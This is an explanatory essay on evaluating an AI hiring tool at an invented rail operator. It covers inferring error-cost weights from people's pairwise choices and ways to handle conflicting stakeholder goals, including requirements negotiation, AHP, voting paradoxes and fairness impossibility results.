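| | Tool says interview | Tool says reject |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicant | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Unqualified applicant | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Each entry is a share of all applicants. TP and FN always add up to the share who are capable, and TN and FP to the share who aren't, so TP and TN alone describe the whole tool. The simplest metric is a weighted sum:

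score = *a* × TP + *b* × TN

Rejecting a capable applicant lowers TP, so *a* is the weight on that error, and *b* is the weight on an unnecessary interview. Doubling both weights doesn't change which tool scores higher, so Hiranandani and colleagues set *a* = cos θ and *b* = sin θ, which leaves one unknown, the angle θ. At 0° only rejections of capable applicants count, at 90° only unnecessary interviews count, and at 45° both errors count equally. The ratio of the two weights is *a*/*b* = 1/tan θ.

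### Why a few comparisons are enough

The pairs of TP and TN that some tool could achieve form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. The operator could reach such a point by randomly choosing a tool for each applicant, using the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. The combined TP is λTP₁ + (1 − λ)TP₂, and TN is calculated the same way.

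The best tools lie on the upper boundary of this set, where nobody can raise TP without lowering TN. The operator gets there by ranking applicants by their estimated chance of being capable and interviewing everyone above a cut-off. Interviewing one more applicant, whose chance is *p*, adds *a* × *p* to the score on average and takes away *b* × (1 − *p*). This is worthwhile as long as:

*p* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

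As the cut-off moves down the list, the score rises until *p* reaches this value and then falls, so it has a single peak. Convexity also implies this. If the score had two peaks with a dip between them, every point on the straight line joining the peaks would score at least as high as the lower one. The boundary between the peaks lies beyond that line, with higher TP and TN, so the score there can't dip below the lower peak.

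Because there is only one peak, the evaluator can find it by repeatedly halving the range of angles. They divide the range into four equal parts, work out the best tool for each of the three angles that separate the parts, and ask the person to compare the middle tool with each of the other two. If the person prefers one of the other two, the peak is in that tool's half of the range. If the person prefers the middle tool to both, the peak is in the middle half of the range.

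### Four rounds for the rail tool

In this invented example, 500 of 1,000 applicants are capable, and the tool's estimates of each applicant's chance of being capable are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With a cut-off of *t*, the tool rejects 500*t*² capable applicants and sends 500(1 − *t*)² unqualified ones to interview. Each option below gives the number of capable applicants rejected, then the number of unqualified applicants interviewed.

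| Round | Possible angles | Options | Recruiter prefers | Angles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 90° | 43 and 250; 125 and 125; 250 and 43 | 43 and 250 | 0° to 45° |
| 2 | 0° to 45° | 14 and 348; 43 and 250; 80 and 180 | 43 and 250 | 11.3° to 33.8° |
| 3 | 11.3° to 33.8° | 27 and 294; 43 and 250; 61 and 212 | 27 and 294 | 11.3° to 22.5° |
| 4 | 11.3° to 22.5° | 20 and 320; 27 and 294; 35 and 271 | 27 and 294 | 14.1° to 19.7° |

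The midpoint of the last range is 16.9°, and 1/tan 16.9° is about 3.3. For this recruiter, rejecting one capable applicant is therefore about as bad as 3.3 unnecessary interviews, though the figure could be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.0. The matching cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.3), so the tool should recommend anyone with at least a 23% chance of being capable.

Each answer can also be interpreted on its own. In round 2, the recruiter accepted 29 more wrongful rejections to avoid 98 interviews, so avoiding one wrongful rejection can't be worth more to them than avoiding 98 ÷ 29, or about 3.4, interviews.

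The ratio can reverse a decision. Suppose that, per 1,000 applicants, an update avoids 60 unnecessary interviews but rejects 25 additional capable applicants. It makes 35 fewer errors, so its accuracy improves. But judged by the recruiter's choices, the update is worse, because 25 rejections at a ratio of 2.8 matter as much as 70 unnecessary interviews, which is more than the 60 it avoids.

### Precision and assumptions

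The published procedure also compares the tools at the two ends of the range, making four questions per round. Narrowing the angle to within ε radians takes log₂(π/2ε) rounds, rounded up. Five rounds, or 20 questions, leave a range just under 0.05 radians (about 3°), and halving it again takes four more questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can reduce the number of questions by more than a constant factor. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*, later reduced the number of questions per round to at most three.

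The guarantee for a weighted sum assumes that the evaluator can estimate each applicant's chance of being capable, and that these chances vary smoothly, without gaps or large clusters. It also assumes that people choose correctly unless two options differ by less than some small amount δ on their own metric. The error in either weight is then at most:

√2 ε + (2/*k*₀) √(2*k*₁δ)

Here *k*₀ and *k*₁ are lower and upper limits on how densely applicants cluster around the best cut-off. Asking more questions shrinks the first term but not the second, so it can't make up for careless answers.

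The search can also get stuck when the dataset is small, because the boundary then has steps. In simulations with 569 patients, the search missed the true angle by more than 0.11 radians in 7% to 43% of cases, depending on the model's settings. With 19,020 records from another dataset, it missed by that much in at most 7% of cases. The rail operator's batches of 160 applications would be too small by themselves.

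### Ten people and a cancer test

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried the method on real people for the first time. Ten graduate students and graduates, aged 25 to 28, compared versions of software that labels patients as at high or low risk of cancer. When the search finished, the researchers showed each person 15 more pairs and checked how often the person chose the version that the inferred metric rated better.

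Agreement ranged from 73% to 100% and averaged 91%, which is less impressive than it sounds because some of the test choices were easy. According to Hiranandani's thesis, which reports the same study in more detail, the researchers drew the test options at random from a circular region of possible results. If they drew them evenly, one option was better on both errors in about half the pairs, and any sensible metric would favor it. Guessing on the other pairs would then give about 75% agreement overall. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison.

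The ten people's choices implied that missing a cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and for six of them the ratio was between 6 and 7. The highest ratios are imprecise, because the final range for a ratio of 31 runs from about 20 to 63. By contrast, *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports that people would on average accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more bowel cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. Different medical situations may explain much of the gap between 2,250 and the ten people's ratios, but the search couldn't have returned a ratio above 63 whatever they chose. The difference between cancer and polyps also shows that the ratio depends heavily on what the test misses. Similarly, the operator might need one weight for rejecting a capable applicant when ten others are available and another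 for when the post will stay empty.

All ten people knew that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Ali and colleagues see this as support for inferring the ratio from people's choices. But people would also be unsure if they had no settled ratio, and the search would produce a number even then.

People may also answer inconsistently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that people changed their answers to controversial moral questions about 10% to 18% of the time, more often when they answered slowly or found the choice hard. Comparisons between classifiers may be steadier, but an early mistake restricts all later estimates. If the recruiter had preferred 125 and 125 in round 1, the evaluator would have kept 22.5° to 67.5°, and no later answer could have produced a ratio above 2.4. Repeating a few early questions on another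 day would be an easy way to check for inconsistency.

The subjects saw each option as a flow chart and a bar chart. After a few rounds they tended to ignore the bar charts, and some looked only at the two errors. Some took "labelled as high risk" to mean the true diagnosis. Rounding to 100 patients could make two different options look the same, so the thesis recommends a larger base, such as 10,000. People also asked for error rates among patients with and without cancer, and for a description of the financial cost, distress and side effects of each error. The researchers turned these requests into guidelines but did not test whether following them changes the answers. Besides making the questions easier, describing the distress might well change the weights.

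### Fairness and other additions

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, added differences between groups:

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups

The evaluator finds the parts one at a time. In the first set of questions, every option treats all groups alike, so there are no gaps between groups and the evaluator can work out the error weights from the choices. In the second set, everyone in one group gets the same result, which fixes the direction of each gap and lets the evaluator find its weight. The evaluator then runs a final search to find λ, the importance of fairness relative to errors. This takes roughly 80 questions with two possible results, two groups and the same precision as before, and roughly 160 with three groups.

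The researchers tested this only on simulated respondents, so the test couldn't show whether real people would find the questions strange. A recruiter, for example, would have to choose between two tools that both interview every foreign-trained applicant, however weak, and differ only in how they treat everyone else.

A weighted sum also counts the hundredth wrongful rejection as no worse than the first. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) handles curved metrics by treating them as straight within small regions, and Hiranandani's thesis extends this to more complicated curves. The evaluator must still choose the metric's general form beforehand. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds money and delay, which a confusion matrix omits, but uses only synthetic data. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*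 (2026) describes a related procedure for classifiers that can return several labels when the correct one is uncertain.

### Learning weights for hiring and for written answers

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) is the study closest to the rail tool, but it used a different calculation. Yokota and Nakao asked 837 American crowd workers to choose 20 times between two imaginary job-matching models. Each question listed ten applicants with their race, their expertise, whether an employer had hired them and what each model predicted. The researchers estimated how much each person valued seven metrics, including accuracy and three measures of fairness, and sorted people into five clusters by their preferences. Under their statistical model, people are more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option, so one inconsistent answer distorts the estimate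 less than it would in a search by halves.

Twenty choices is a small number for estimating seven overlapping weights. Everyone in the sample had a job, so they represent rejected applicants poorly. The models' accuracy was measured against employers' past hiring decisions, so rejecting a capable person would count as correct if an employer had also rejected them.

Weights from one setting may not suit another. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) found no significant difference in people's trade-offs across decisions about jobs, mortgages, insurance and prison, except in two trade-offs between fairness and privacy. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that preferences were the same, so the operator shouldn't reuse a bank's weights.

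People's choices can also set how many points each item in a rubric is worth. *EcomWriteBench* (2026) learned these weights from human preferences between pieces of writing for online shops. On held-out comparisons, its scores agreed with people 85.2% of the time with one set of weights, 87.1% with weights for each category and 89.0% with weights for each task. The operator might therefore need different weights for the chatbot's summaries and its answers to recruiters' questions. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to benchmark questions, using preferences between whole models.

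A method that takes less effort is to have a language model judge which criteria matter more. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports that this improved agreement with preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. The model compares every pair of criteria, so ten criteria need 45 comparisons and 50 need 1,225. The paper acknowledges that the model may lack the knowledge to weigh criteria in fields such as healthcare, and leaves comparisons by experts to future work. The larger problem for a deployment is that these weights come from a model, not from anyone the system affects.

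### Errors that nobody put on the list

When people choose between confusion matrices, their choices can't reflect anything the matrices don't count. For example, two tools that each reject 27 capable applicants per 1,000 could look identical to a recruiter, even if those applicants come from all backgrounds with one tool and all trained abroad with the other.

Researchers who study choices about medical screening have the same problem, and they work on the list of features before asking people to choose. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* started with 13 features of a test, drawn from earlier research, and had 100 members of the public rank their importance. The final choices covered four features, including false positives and false negatives, but not the type of test or where it takes place.

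Comparing actual outputs makes it easier to find errors that nobody anticipated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses comparisons between a model's answers to find new criteria and overlooked errors during training. An evaluator could do something similar by showing recruiters two summaries of the same application and asking why they prefer one. The evaluator needs the explanation because, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a preference alone doesn't identify which criteria an answer met.

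Asking for the weights directly takes one question, and people can explain their answer. The subjects in the cancer study found comparisons easier, but nobody has shown that the resulting weights are better. Ali and colleagues suggest also collecting a direct guess in future, as a baseline. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) used a method between these two. It showed people a random number of passengers wrongly flagged by security screening and asked, in effect, whether the number should be higher or lower. Combining the answers gives an estimate of the acceptable number, which is closer to a threshold than to a weight.

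The operator could ask each person for a guess, run the comparisons, and then show them the result in plain terms: "Your choices mean that you would turn away one capable applicant to avoid four unnecessary interviews, but not to avoid three." Someone who objects has either misread the options or learned something about their own priorities, and the evaluator should find out which before using the number. A rejected applicant who answered the same questions might get a ratio of 10, and metric elicitation has no rule for choosing between that and the recruiter's 3.3.

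## When groups want different things

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the recruiter's ratio of 3.3 puts the interview cut-off at a 23% chance of being capable, and the applicant's ratio of 10 puts it at 9%. Using the applicant's cut-off instead of the recruiter's would spare 23 capable applicants a rejection and add about 119 unnecessary interviews.

The evaluator should find out why the two people differ before anyone looks for a compromise, because each cause needs a different remedy. They may mean different things by "capable". The recruiter may believe that rejected applicants soon find similar work elsewhere, or may have no time for more interviews. Or the two may agree on all of this and still disagree about how much a lost chance matters.

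| Type of conflict | At the rail operator | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Recruiters call an applicant capable if they hold the right certificate, controllers if they could handle a disruption | The two sides sort the same few applications differently | Agree on one definition, or use two names |
| Fact | A manager believes that recruiters open every file, and recruiters say they can't | Both sides can name an observation that would settle it | Collect the data |
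| Resources | Applicants want a person to read every file, and recruiters have 90 minutes | It would disappear with more time or money | Add resources or set priorities |
| Value | People accept the same figures but disagree about how many wrongful rejections a faster process is worth | It remains when everything else is settled | Negotiate, or have an accountable person decide by a rule agreed beforehand |

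It makes sense to check for the types in this order because sorting five applications together takes an hour, while a negotiation can take months. *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996) gives an example of the time a team can waste by skipping the check. An operating system was required to finish every command within two seconds. The designers spent many days trying and failing to speed up one operation that needed a lot of disk access. An analyst then pointed out that they only had to display a message showing how long the operation would take. The designers had treated the problem as a shortage of computing power because they didn't know that the users wanted quick feedback.

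People can also misclassify a conflict on purpose. A manager who dislikes what applicants want can treat a disagreement about values as a question of fact and keep asking for more data. A good test is to ask the manager beforehand which result would change their mind.

### Keeping a record of the disagreement

Easterbrook, Finkelstein and colleagues (1994), in *Co-ordinating Distributed ViewPoints*, proposed letting people on a software project keep separate specifications, even if these contradict one another. Teams had often kept a single shared specification and blocked any change that contradicted it. Each separate specification, or "ViewPoint", has an owner and contains a notation, the area it covers, the owner's statements about that area, a plan for developing them and a history of changes. The method sets out which relationships should hold between ViewPoints, and owners check them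 when useful.

In their example, Anne draws an overview of a system and Bob works out one part in detail. Both notice that an output is missing, and they add it under different names. Both can keep working, and when they later compare the diagrams, the mismatch prompts a conversation.

In *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo list several options for a team that finds an inconsistency. Besides resolving it, the team can ignore it, defer it until more is known, change the rule it breaks, or reduce the damage. The researchers studied a NASA specification of about 300 pages in which a flowchart no longer matched the text beside it. A typical review of the document raised several hundred issues, far more than the developers had the resources to fix. The developers left the flowchart as it was and added a note that the text took precedence.

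A tolerated conflict can become dangerous when circumstances change. The Ariane 4 rocket's software did not meet a safety requirement to handle every numerical error, because engineers had switched off some of the handling to save memory and time. They had correctly shown that one of the unhandled errors could not occur on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 reused the software on a different trajectory, but nobody repeated the analysis. The error occurred and the rocket was lost. If the rail operator decides to live with an unmet demand from applicants, it should write down what would make it reconsider, such as a new model from the vendor or a batch of more than 200 applications.

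Comparing groups two at a time can miss a conflict, as Nuseibeh and colleagues show with a short proof in logic. The same can happen in a recruitment office. Suppose applicants want a person to spend three minutes on each of 160 applications, which takes eight hours. Recruiters want only one recruiter to work on the batch, for at most four hours a day. Operations managers want the interview list closed the same day. Any two of these wishes are compatible. For example, closing the list a day later would satisfy both applicants and recruiters. But all three together are impossible, and meeting with the groups two at a time might never reveal this.

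The evidence for this approach consists mainly of case studies by the people who developed it. In *Restructuring Requirements Specifications for Managing Inconsistency and Change*, for example, Russo, Nuseibeh and Kramer split part of a NASA specification into viewpoints to find inconsistencies. These studies show that engineers can use the method, but not that it leads to better systems than ordinary meetings. Some engineers also disputed the inconsistencies, replying that the analyst's model was wrong or that they had already fixed the problem. A manager whose bonus depends on one side of a conflict may find it even harder to admit that the conflict exists.

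Researchers disagree about whether a team must eventually settle every conflict. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, think conflicts must be resolved "sooner or later" for development to succeed, while Nuseibeh and colleagues found that some inconsistencies never get fixed and do little harm. For an evaluator, the answer depends on what the conflict affects. A context brief can keep two definitions of fairness for years, but the tool runs with one cut-off at a time, so if the groups don't settle on one, whoever configures the tool will choose it for them.

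### Goals that clash only under certain conditions

Some goals conflict only occasionally, so people can miss the conflict when writing them down. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a pump in a mine. One goal is to run the pump when the water is high, and another is to keep it off when there is methane. An engineer can satisfy both until the mine has high water and methane at the same time.

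Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, calls this divergence, and calls the circumstance that brings it out a boundary condition. For two goals *G₁* and *G₂*, known facts about the setting *Dom* and a boundary condition *B*, the definition requires that:

*Dom* ∧ *B* ∧ *G₁* ∧ *G₂* ⊨ false

The goals contradict each other whenever *B* holds. Dropping either goal must remove the contradiction, so that the conflict is between the two. *B* also can't be the statement that the goals aren't both met, since that would make any pair of goals divergent.

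At the rail operator, applicants may want a manager to answer every escalated case before the interview list closes, while operations staff may want the list to close within five days. If only one manager can answer, the two goals conflict when that manager is away for a week. The operator could appoint a deputy, keep the list open for escalated cases only, or bar the manager from taking leave while a list is open, but each option would burden different people.

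Boundary conditions show evaluators what a trial has to include. If the manager is present throughout a three-week trial, the operator will record 100% of cases answered and 100% of lists closed on time, and conclude that the goals are compatible.

Software can find some boundary conditions automatically. Degiovanni and colleagues wrote goals as formulas in temporal logic, which can express ideas such as "always" and "eventually", and searched for situations in which no behaviour of the system could satisfy all the goals. Their program took between 0.2 and 12 seconds to analyse each of nine small specifications, but the results were hard to read. The condition for an ambulance dispatch system contained 42 basic statements joined by 58 logical operators. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) later used a search that imitates natural selection to find conditions that related methods could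 not produce. Both methods need goals precise enough to write as formulas, such as "the list closes within five days". Somebody would have to define "applicants get a fair chance" before either method could use it. An evaluator without such software can ask each group to describe the worst week of last year and check whether every goal could have been met that week.

### Negotiation in which everyone should win

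Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, based a negotiation method on a principle he called Theory W, which *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* quotes as "Make everyone a winner". In *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions* (1994), Boehm, Bose and colleagues criticised existing methods for considering only developers, users and customers. They also wanted to include people such as maintainers and, sometimes, the public.

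In the WinWin method, everyone first states their win conditions, meaning what they need from the project. The group then records each clash between win conditions as an issue, proposes options for resolving it, and adopts one as an agreement. In the conflict over 160 applications, the issue is that one recruiter working four hours cannot read every file the same day. The options include a second recruiter, a later closing date, and a shorter first reading for applicants who lack a compulsory certificate. The group might agree to add a second recruiter for any batch of more than 80 applications.

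*Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns* (Egyed and Boehm, 1999) describes two experiments that tested WinWin with teams at Boehm's university. In 1995, 23 teams of three negotiated requirements for a hypothetical library system, and in 1996, 14 teams of six did so for real digital libraries. The teams with real projects took longer to resolve conflicts and to think of options. In both years some participants contributed far more than others. Users and customers were most active in stating goals, and developers in identifying conflicts and options.

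That division of labour could be a problem in AI evaluation, because if the vendor's staff propose all the options, applicants can only choose among solutions that suit the vendor. We can't tell from the comparison how much realism slows people down, because the 1996 teams were twice as large.

Boehm and Egyed (1998) report in *Software requirements negotiation* that WinWin made people more cooperative and reduced friction, and that most win conditions weren't controversial. The second finding is probably more useful, because an evaluator can list every group's conditions, set aside the undisputed ones, and spend the meetings on the rest.

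However, a library project gives people good reason to cooperate, because nobody gets a library if the negotiation fails. The rail operator can go on hiring without an agreement, and a rejected applicant has nothing to bargain with. "Everyone wins" also requires an option that satisfies everyone. When there isn't one, a facilitator under pressure to reach agreement may persuade the weakest party to say it has won when it has lost.

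### Ranking requirements in pairs

When the conflict is over resources, the groups have to decide what to do first. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) derives priorities from comparisons between pairs of items. Suppose an applicants' representative compares three requirements on the method's scale from 1 (equal value) to 9 (extremely different), with these invented answers:

| | Reading every file | Closing on time | Explaining rejections |
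|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every file | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Closing on time | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Explaining rejections | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The evaluator divides each entry by the total of its column, then averages each row. Reading every file gets 63% of the value, closing on time 26% and explaining rejections 11%. The representative's answers aren't perfectly consistent. Three times three would make reading every file nine times as valuable as explaining rejections, but the representative said five. AHP measures this with a consistency ratio, which is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and about 1 for random ones. Here it is 0.03, well below the usual limit of 0.10.

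Karlsson and Ryan (1997), in *A Cost–Value Approach for Prioritizing Requirements*, tried the method on two telecommunications projects at Ericsson. In the first, experienced project members compared all 91 pairs of 14 requirements, once by value to customers and once by cost, which took about an hour. Four requirements accounted for 61% of the value. Dropping three others would have kept 94% of the value for 78% of the cost. The second project, with 11 requirements, gave a similar result.

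These figures are less reliable than they look. The consistency ratios in the first project were 0.18, nearly twice the usual limit, and participants found the comparisons tedious and sometimes lost track. The percentages are also the participants' own estimates, and the study didn't check whether customers later valued what the team chose. The main limitation for understanding conflicts between groups is that project members stood in for the customers, so nobody with opposing interests took part.

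AHP can even hide a conflict if the evaluator merges the groups' answers. Suppose applicants say that reading every file is five times as valuable as closing on time, and operations staff say the reverse. The usual way to combine such ratios is to multiply them and take the square root:

√(5 × 1/5) = 1

The merged table would show the two requirements as equally valuable, which nobody believes. Its consistency ratio could still be excellent, because the ratio measures contradictions within one set of answers, not disagreement between people. Each group should therefore fill in its own table. One group might give explaining rejections a weight of 11% and another 60%, and an operator that saw only the average might drop the requirement.

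### Three configurations and three winners

Once every group has its own scores, somebody still has to combine them or choose between them. In this invented example, three groups rate three ways of setting up the hiring tool from 0 to 10:

- A: recruiters read every application before they see its rank, and the list closes a week late.
- B: recruiters read only the applications near the interview line, with no time limit, and the list closes a month late.
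- C: the tool rejects the lower half of the applicants by itself, and the list closes the same day.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Recruiters | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Operations staff | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Configuration C has the highest total score, but the operator would choose A if it wanted the lowest score from any group to be as high as possible, because no group scores A below 3.

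No option wins a majority vote against both of the others. Applicants and operations staff prefer A to B, applicants and recruiters prefer B to C, and recruiters and operations staff prefer C to A. If the groups vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair they start with. C wins if they start with A and B, A wins if they start with B and C, and B wins if they start with A and C. A manager who sets the order can therefore get any result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, unless it lets one person decide everything.

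Which option has the highest total depends on how the groups are weighted. If applicants count double because they have the most to lose, the totals become 28, 23 and 21, and A wins. Any applicant weight above 1.125 puts A ahead. Counting the three groups equally is also a choice of weights, and it gives each applicant less weight than each recruiter because there are far more applicants.

Adding scores also assumes that a point means the same to every group. A recruiter's drop from 8 to 3 might mean an extra hour's work a day, while an applicant's drop from 10 to 5 might mean losing a good chance at a career. If a recruiter's point counts half as much as anyone else's, the totals are 16.5, 12.5 and 15, so A wins instead of C. The scores alone can't show whether this adjustment is right.

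The worst-off rule instead depends on comparing the levels of different groups' scores. If recruiters score everything two points lower simply because they are harsh markers, C still has the highest total. But A's lowest score falls from 3 to 1, which moves A from first place to last under the worst-off rule. Majority voting avoids both problems because it ignores how strongly people feel, but ignoring this is also its weakness.

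Averaging the ratios from metric elicitation runs into a similar problem. The average of 3.3 and 10 is about 6.7, which gives a cut-off of 13%. The evaluator could equally well invert the ratios and ask how many wrongful rejections one unnecessary interview is worth. The answers are then 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2 and give a cut-off of 17%. Both calculations look neutral, but the choice between them changes who is rejected.

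The groups should agree on the decision rule before they score anything, because anyone who has seen the scores can choose the rule that selects their favourite.

### A conflict that no negotiation removes

Sometimes it is mathematically impossible to give every group what it wants, however willing the groups are to compromise. The best-known case in AI is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed why both statements could be true.

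For hiring, the quantities are:

- *p*, the share of a group's applicants who are capable
- PPV, the share of invited applicants who are capable (also called precision)
- FNR, the share of capable applicants whom the tool rejects
- FPR, the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool invites

The tool invites a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group who are capable. For each of them, it invites (1 − PPV)/PPV people who aren't. Dividing by the share of unqualified applicants, 1 − *p*, gives:

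FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never invites an applicant who isn't capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply from each group, and that 30% of foreign-trained applicants and 50% of domestic ones are capable.

| | Foreign-trained | Domestic |
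|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 300 | 500 |
| Capable and invited | 240 | 400 |
| Unqualified and invited | 60 | 100 |
| Share of invited who are capable (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of capable who are rejected (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unqualified who are invited (FPR) | 8.6% | 20% |

Invited applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and a qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview in either. But an unqualified domestic applicant is more than twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified foreign-trained one.

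The operator could try to lower the domestic false positive rate to 8.6%. If it keeps PPV at 80%, it can invite only 171 of the 500 capable domestic applicants, so 66% of them miss out instead of 20%. If it keeps rejecting 20% of capable domestic applicants, it needs a tool that is more accurate for that group, and 90% of the domestic applicants it invites will be capable, compared with 80% of invited foreign-trained applicants. It can't raise the foreign-trained false positive rate to 20% at the same PPV, because the tool would have to invite 560 capable people from a group that has only 300.

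Stakeholders can still negotiate which of the three equalities to give up. In hiring, many people would give up equal false positive rates first, since an undeserved interview harms an applicant less than an undeserved rejection. In court, though, a false positive can put somebody in prison. Amsterdam had to choose a fairness measure for a model that screened welfare applications, as the next section describes.

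People should also check how *p* was estimated. If the expert panel doesn't recognise experience on foreign railways, it will count some capable applicants as unqualified, and the 30% will be too low. Part of the seemingly unavoidable conflict would then be a factual dispute that better judgements could settle. The operator can also narrow a real gap, for example by offering a short course in domestic signalling rules before people apply.

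### Models that vote for people

AI researchers have tried to build aggregation into the systems themselves. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation, and a needy one may be a long drive away.

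Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped design how a recipient is chosen for each donation. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation, or wrote explicit rules. The researchers used the answers to model each person's preferences. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank, a method called the Borda count. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share and donors the smallest.

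Most participants felt their models represented them. Compared with the charity's past decisions, the algorithm favoured poorer areas without making volunteers travel noticeably further. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. These results come from past data and one charity, where everyone wanted hungry people to get food. In the rail operator's example, the Borda count would give two points for each first place and one for each second, and A, B and C would tie with three points each.

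Jury learning deals with disagreement among the people who label training data. A model that learns from majority labels will classify a comment as harmless if most annotators do, even if nearly everyone the comment targets disagrees. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The user specifies a jury, such as 12 people including six women and four Black people, and the system fills it with simulated annotators and combines their predicted verdicts. When online moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

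That figure shows that the choice of jury changes decisions, but not that the new decisions are better. The system makes this choice visible, which is its main advantage over an unexamined majority. It doesn't determine who should choose the jury. The jurors, like any simulated stakeholders, can't give or withhold consent. The operator could apply the same idea without the software by setting the make-up of its expert panel in writing and reporting how often foreign-trained members disagree with the rest.

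Averaging people's learned preferences is simpler, but it can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a population of two groups with opposing preferences. Suppose 30% of people care only about wrongful rejections and 70% only about unnecessary interviews. The averaged weights are 0.3 and 0.7, or about 67° on the previous section's angle scale, where 0° and 90° are the two extremes. If disputed choices are spread evenly over the range, the minority wins 26% of them, not 30%. The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. If people exaggerate their preferences to influence the average, the majority wins every dispute whenever the process reaches a stable outcome.

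Other researchers use language models to look for agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a model draft statements from the written opinions of small groups, predict how each member would rank them, and select one by a voting rule. Members then criticised the statement and the model revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators. A statement that everyone can accept is a good start to a negotiation, but it may leave out the number in dispute. For example, people could agree that "recruiters should give every application fair attention" while disagreeing about whether that means 34 seconds or three minutes per application.

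In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026), Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues conclude that existing design methods give little help with trade-offs between values. They propose that teams make these trade-offs explicit, negotiate them with stakeholders and record the reasons for each compromise. The proposal is sensible, but they have not yet tested it on a system.

### Averages, separate figures, floors and vetoes

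An average is easiest to defend when an organisation makes many small decisions, the harms are similar in kind, and the same people gain on some occasions and lose on others. A recruiter who loses ten minutes on one batch may save that time on the next. Applicants to the rail operator usually apply once, so someone else's gain doesn't make up for their loss.

Reporting each group's result separately should be the default, because it takes little effort and shows which groups an improvement leaves worse off. But it doesn't settle which configuration to choose, and a manager who sees 2, 8 and 9 can still choose C. Figures for small groups are also unreliable. And if the operator reports on ten groups, each with an independent 5% chance of looking bad by luck alone, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Each group's result is also an average over people who may disagree. Applicants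 who got the job, for example, may feel differently about configuration C from those the tool rejected.

A floor is a minimum that every group must get before anyone compares totals. The argument for it is that some losses are unacceptable, however much others gain. With a floor of 3, only A passes. Raising the floor to 4 rules out all three, because recruiters give A only 3.

That isn't necessarily a failure, since it can prompt the groups to look for a new option. Suppose the operator hires temporary staff to check certificates, so that recruiters can read every application and close the list two days late. Applicants give this configuration, D, 9 points, recruiters 7 and operations staff 6. It has the highest total, 22, and clears the floor easily. The operator has resolved part of a conflict over values by paying for temporary staff. But C would still beat D in a majority vote, because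 recruiters and operations staff each slightly prefer it. Choosing C over D would give those two groups four more points in total, but applicants would lose seven.

A floor that is set too low protects nobody. Groups that know about the floor also have a reason to understate their scores, so it is safer to base it on something observable, such as the share of capable applicants in each group who miss an interview, than on a satisfaction score.

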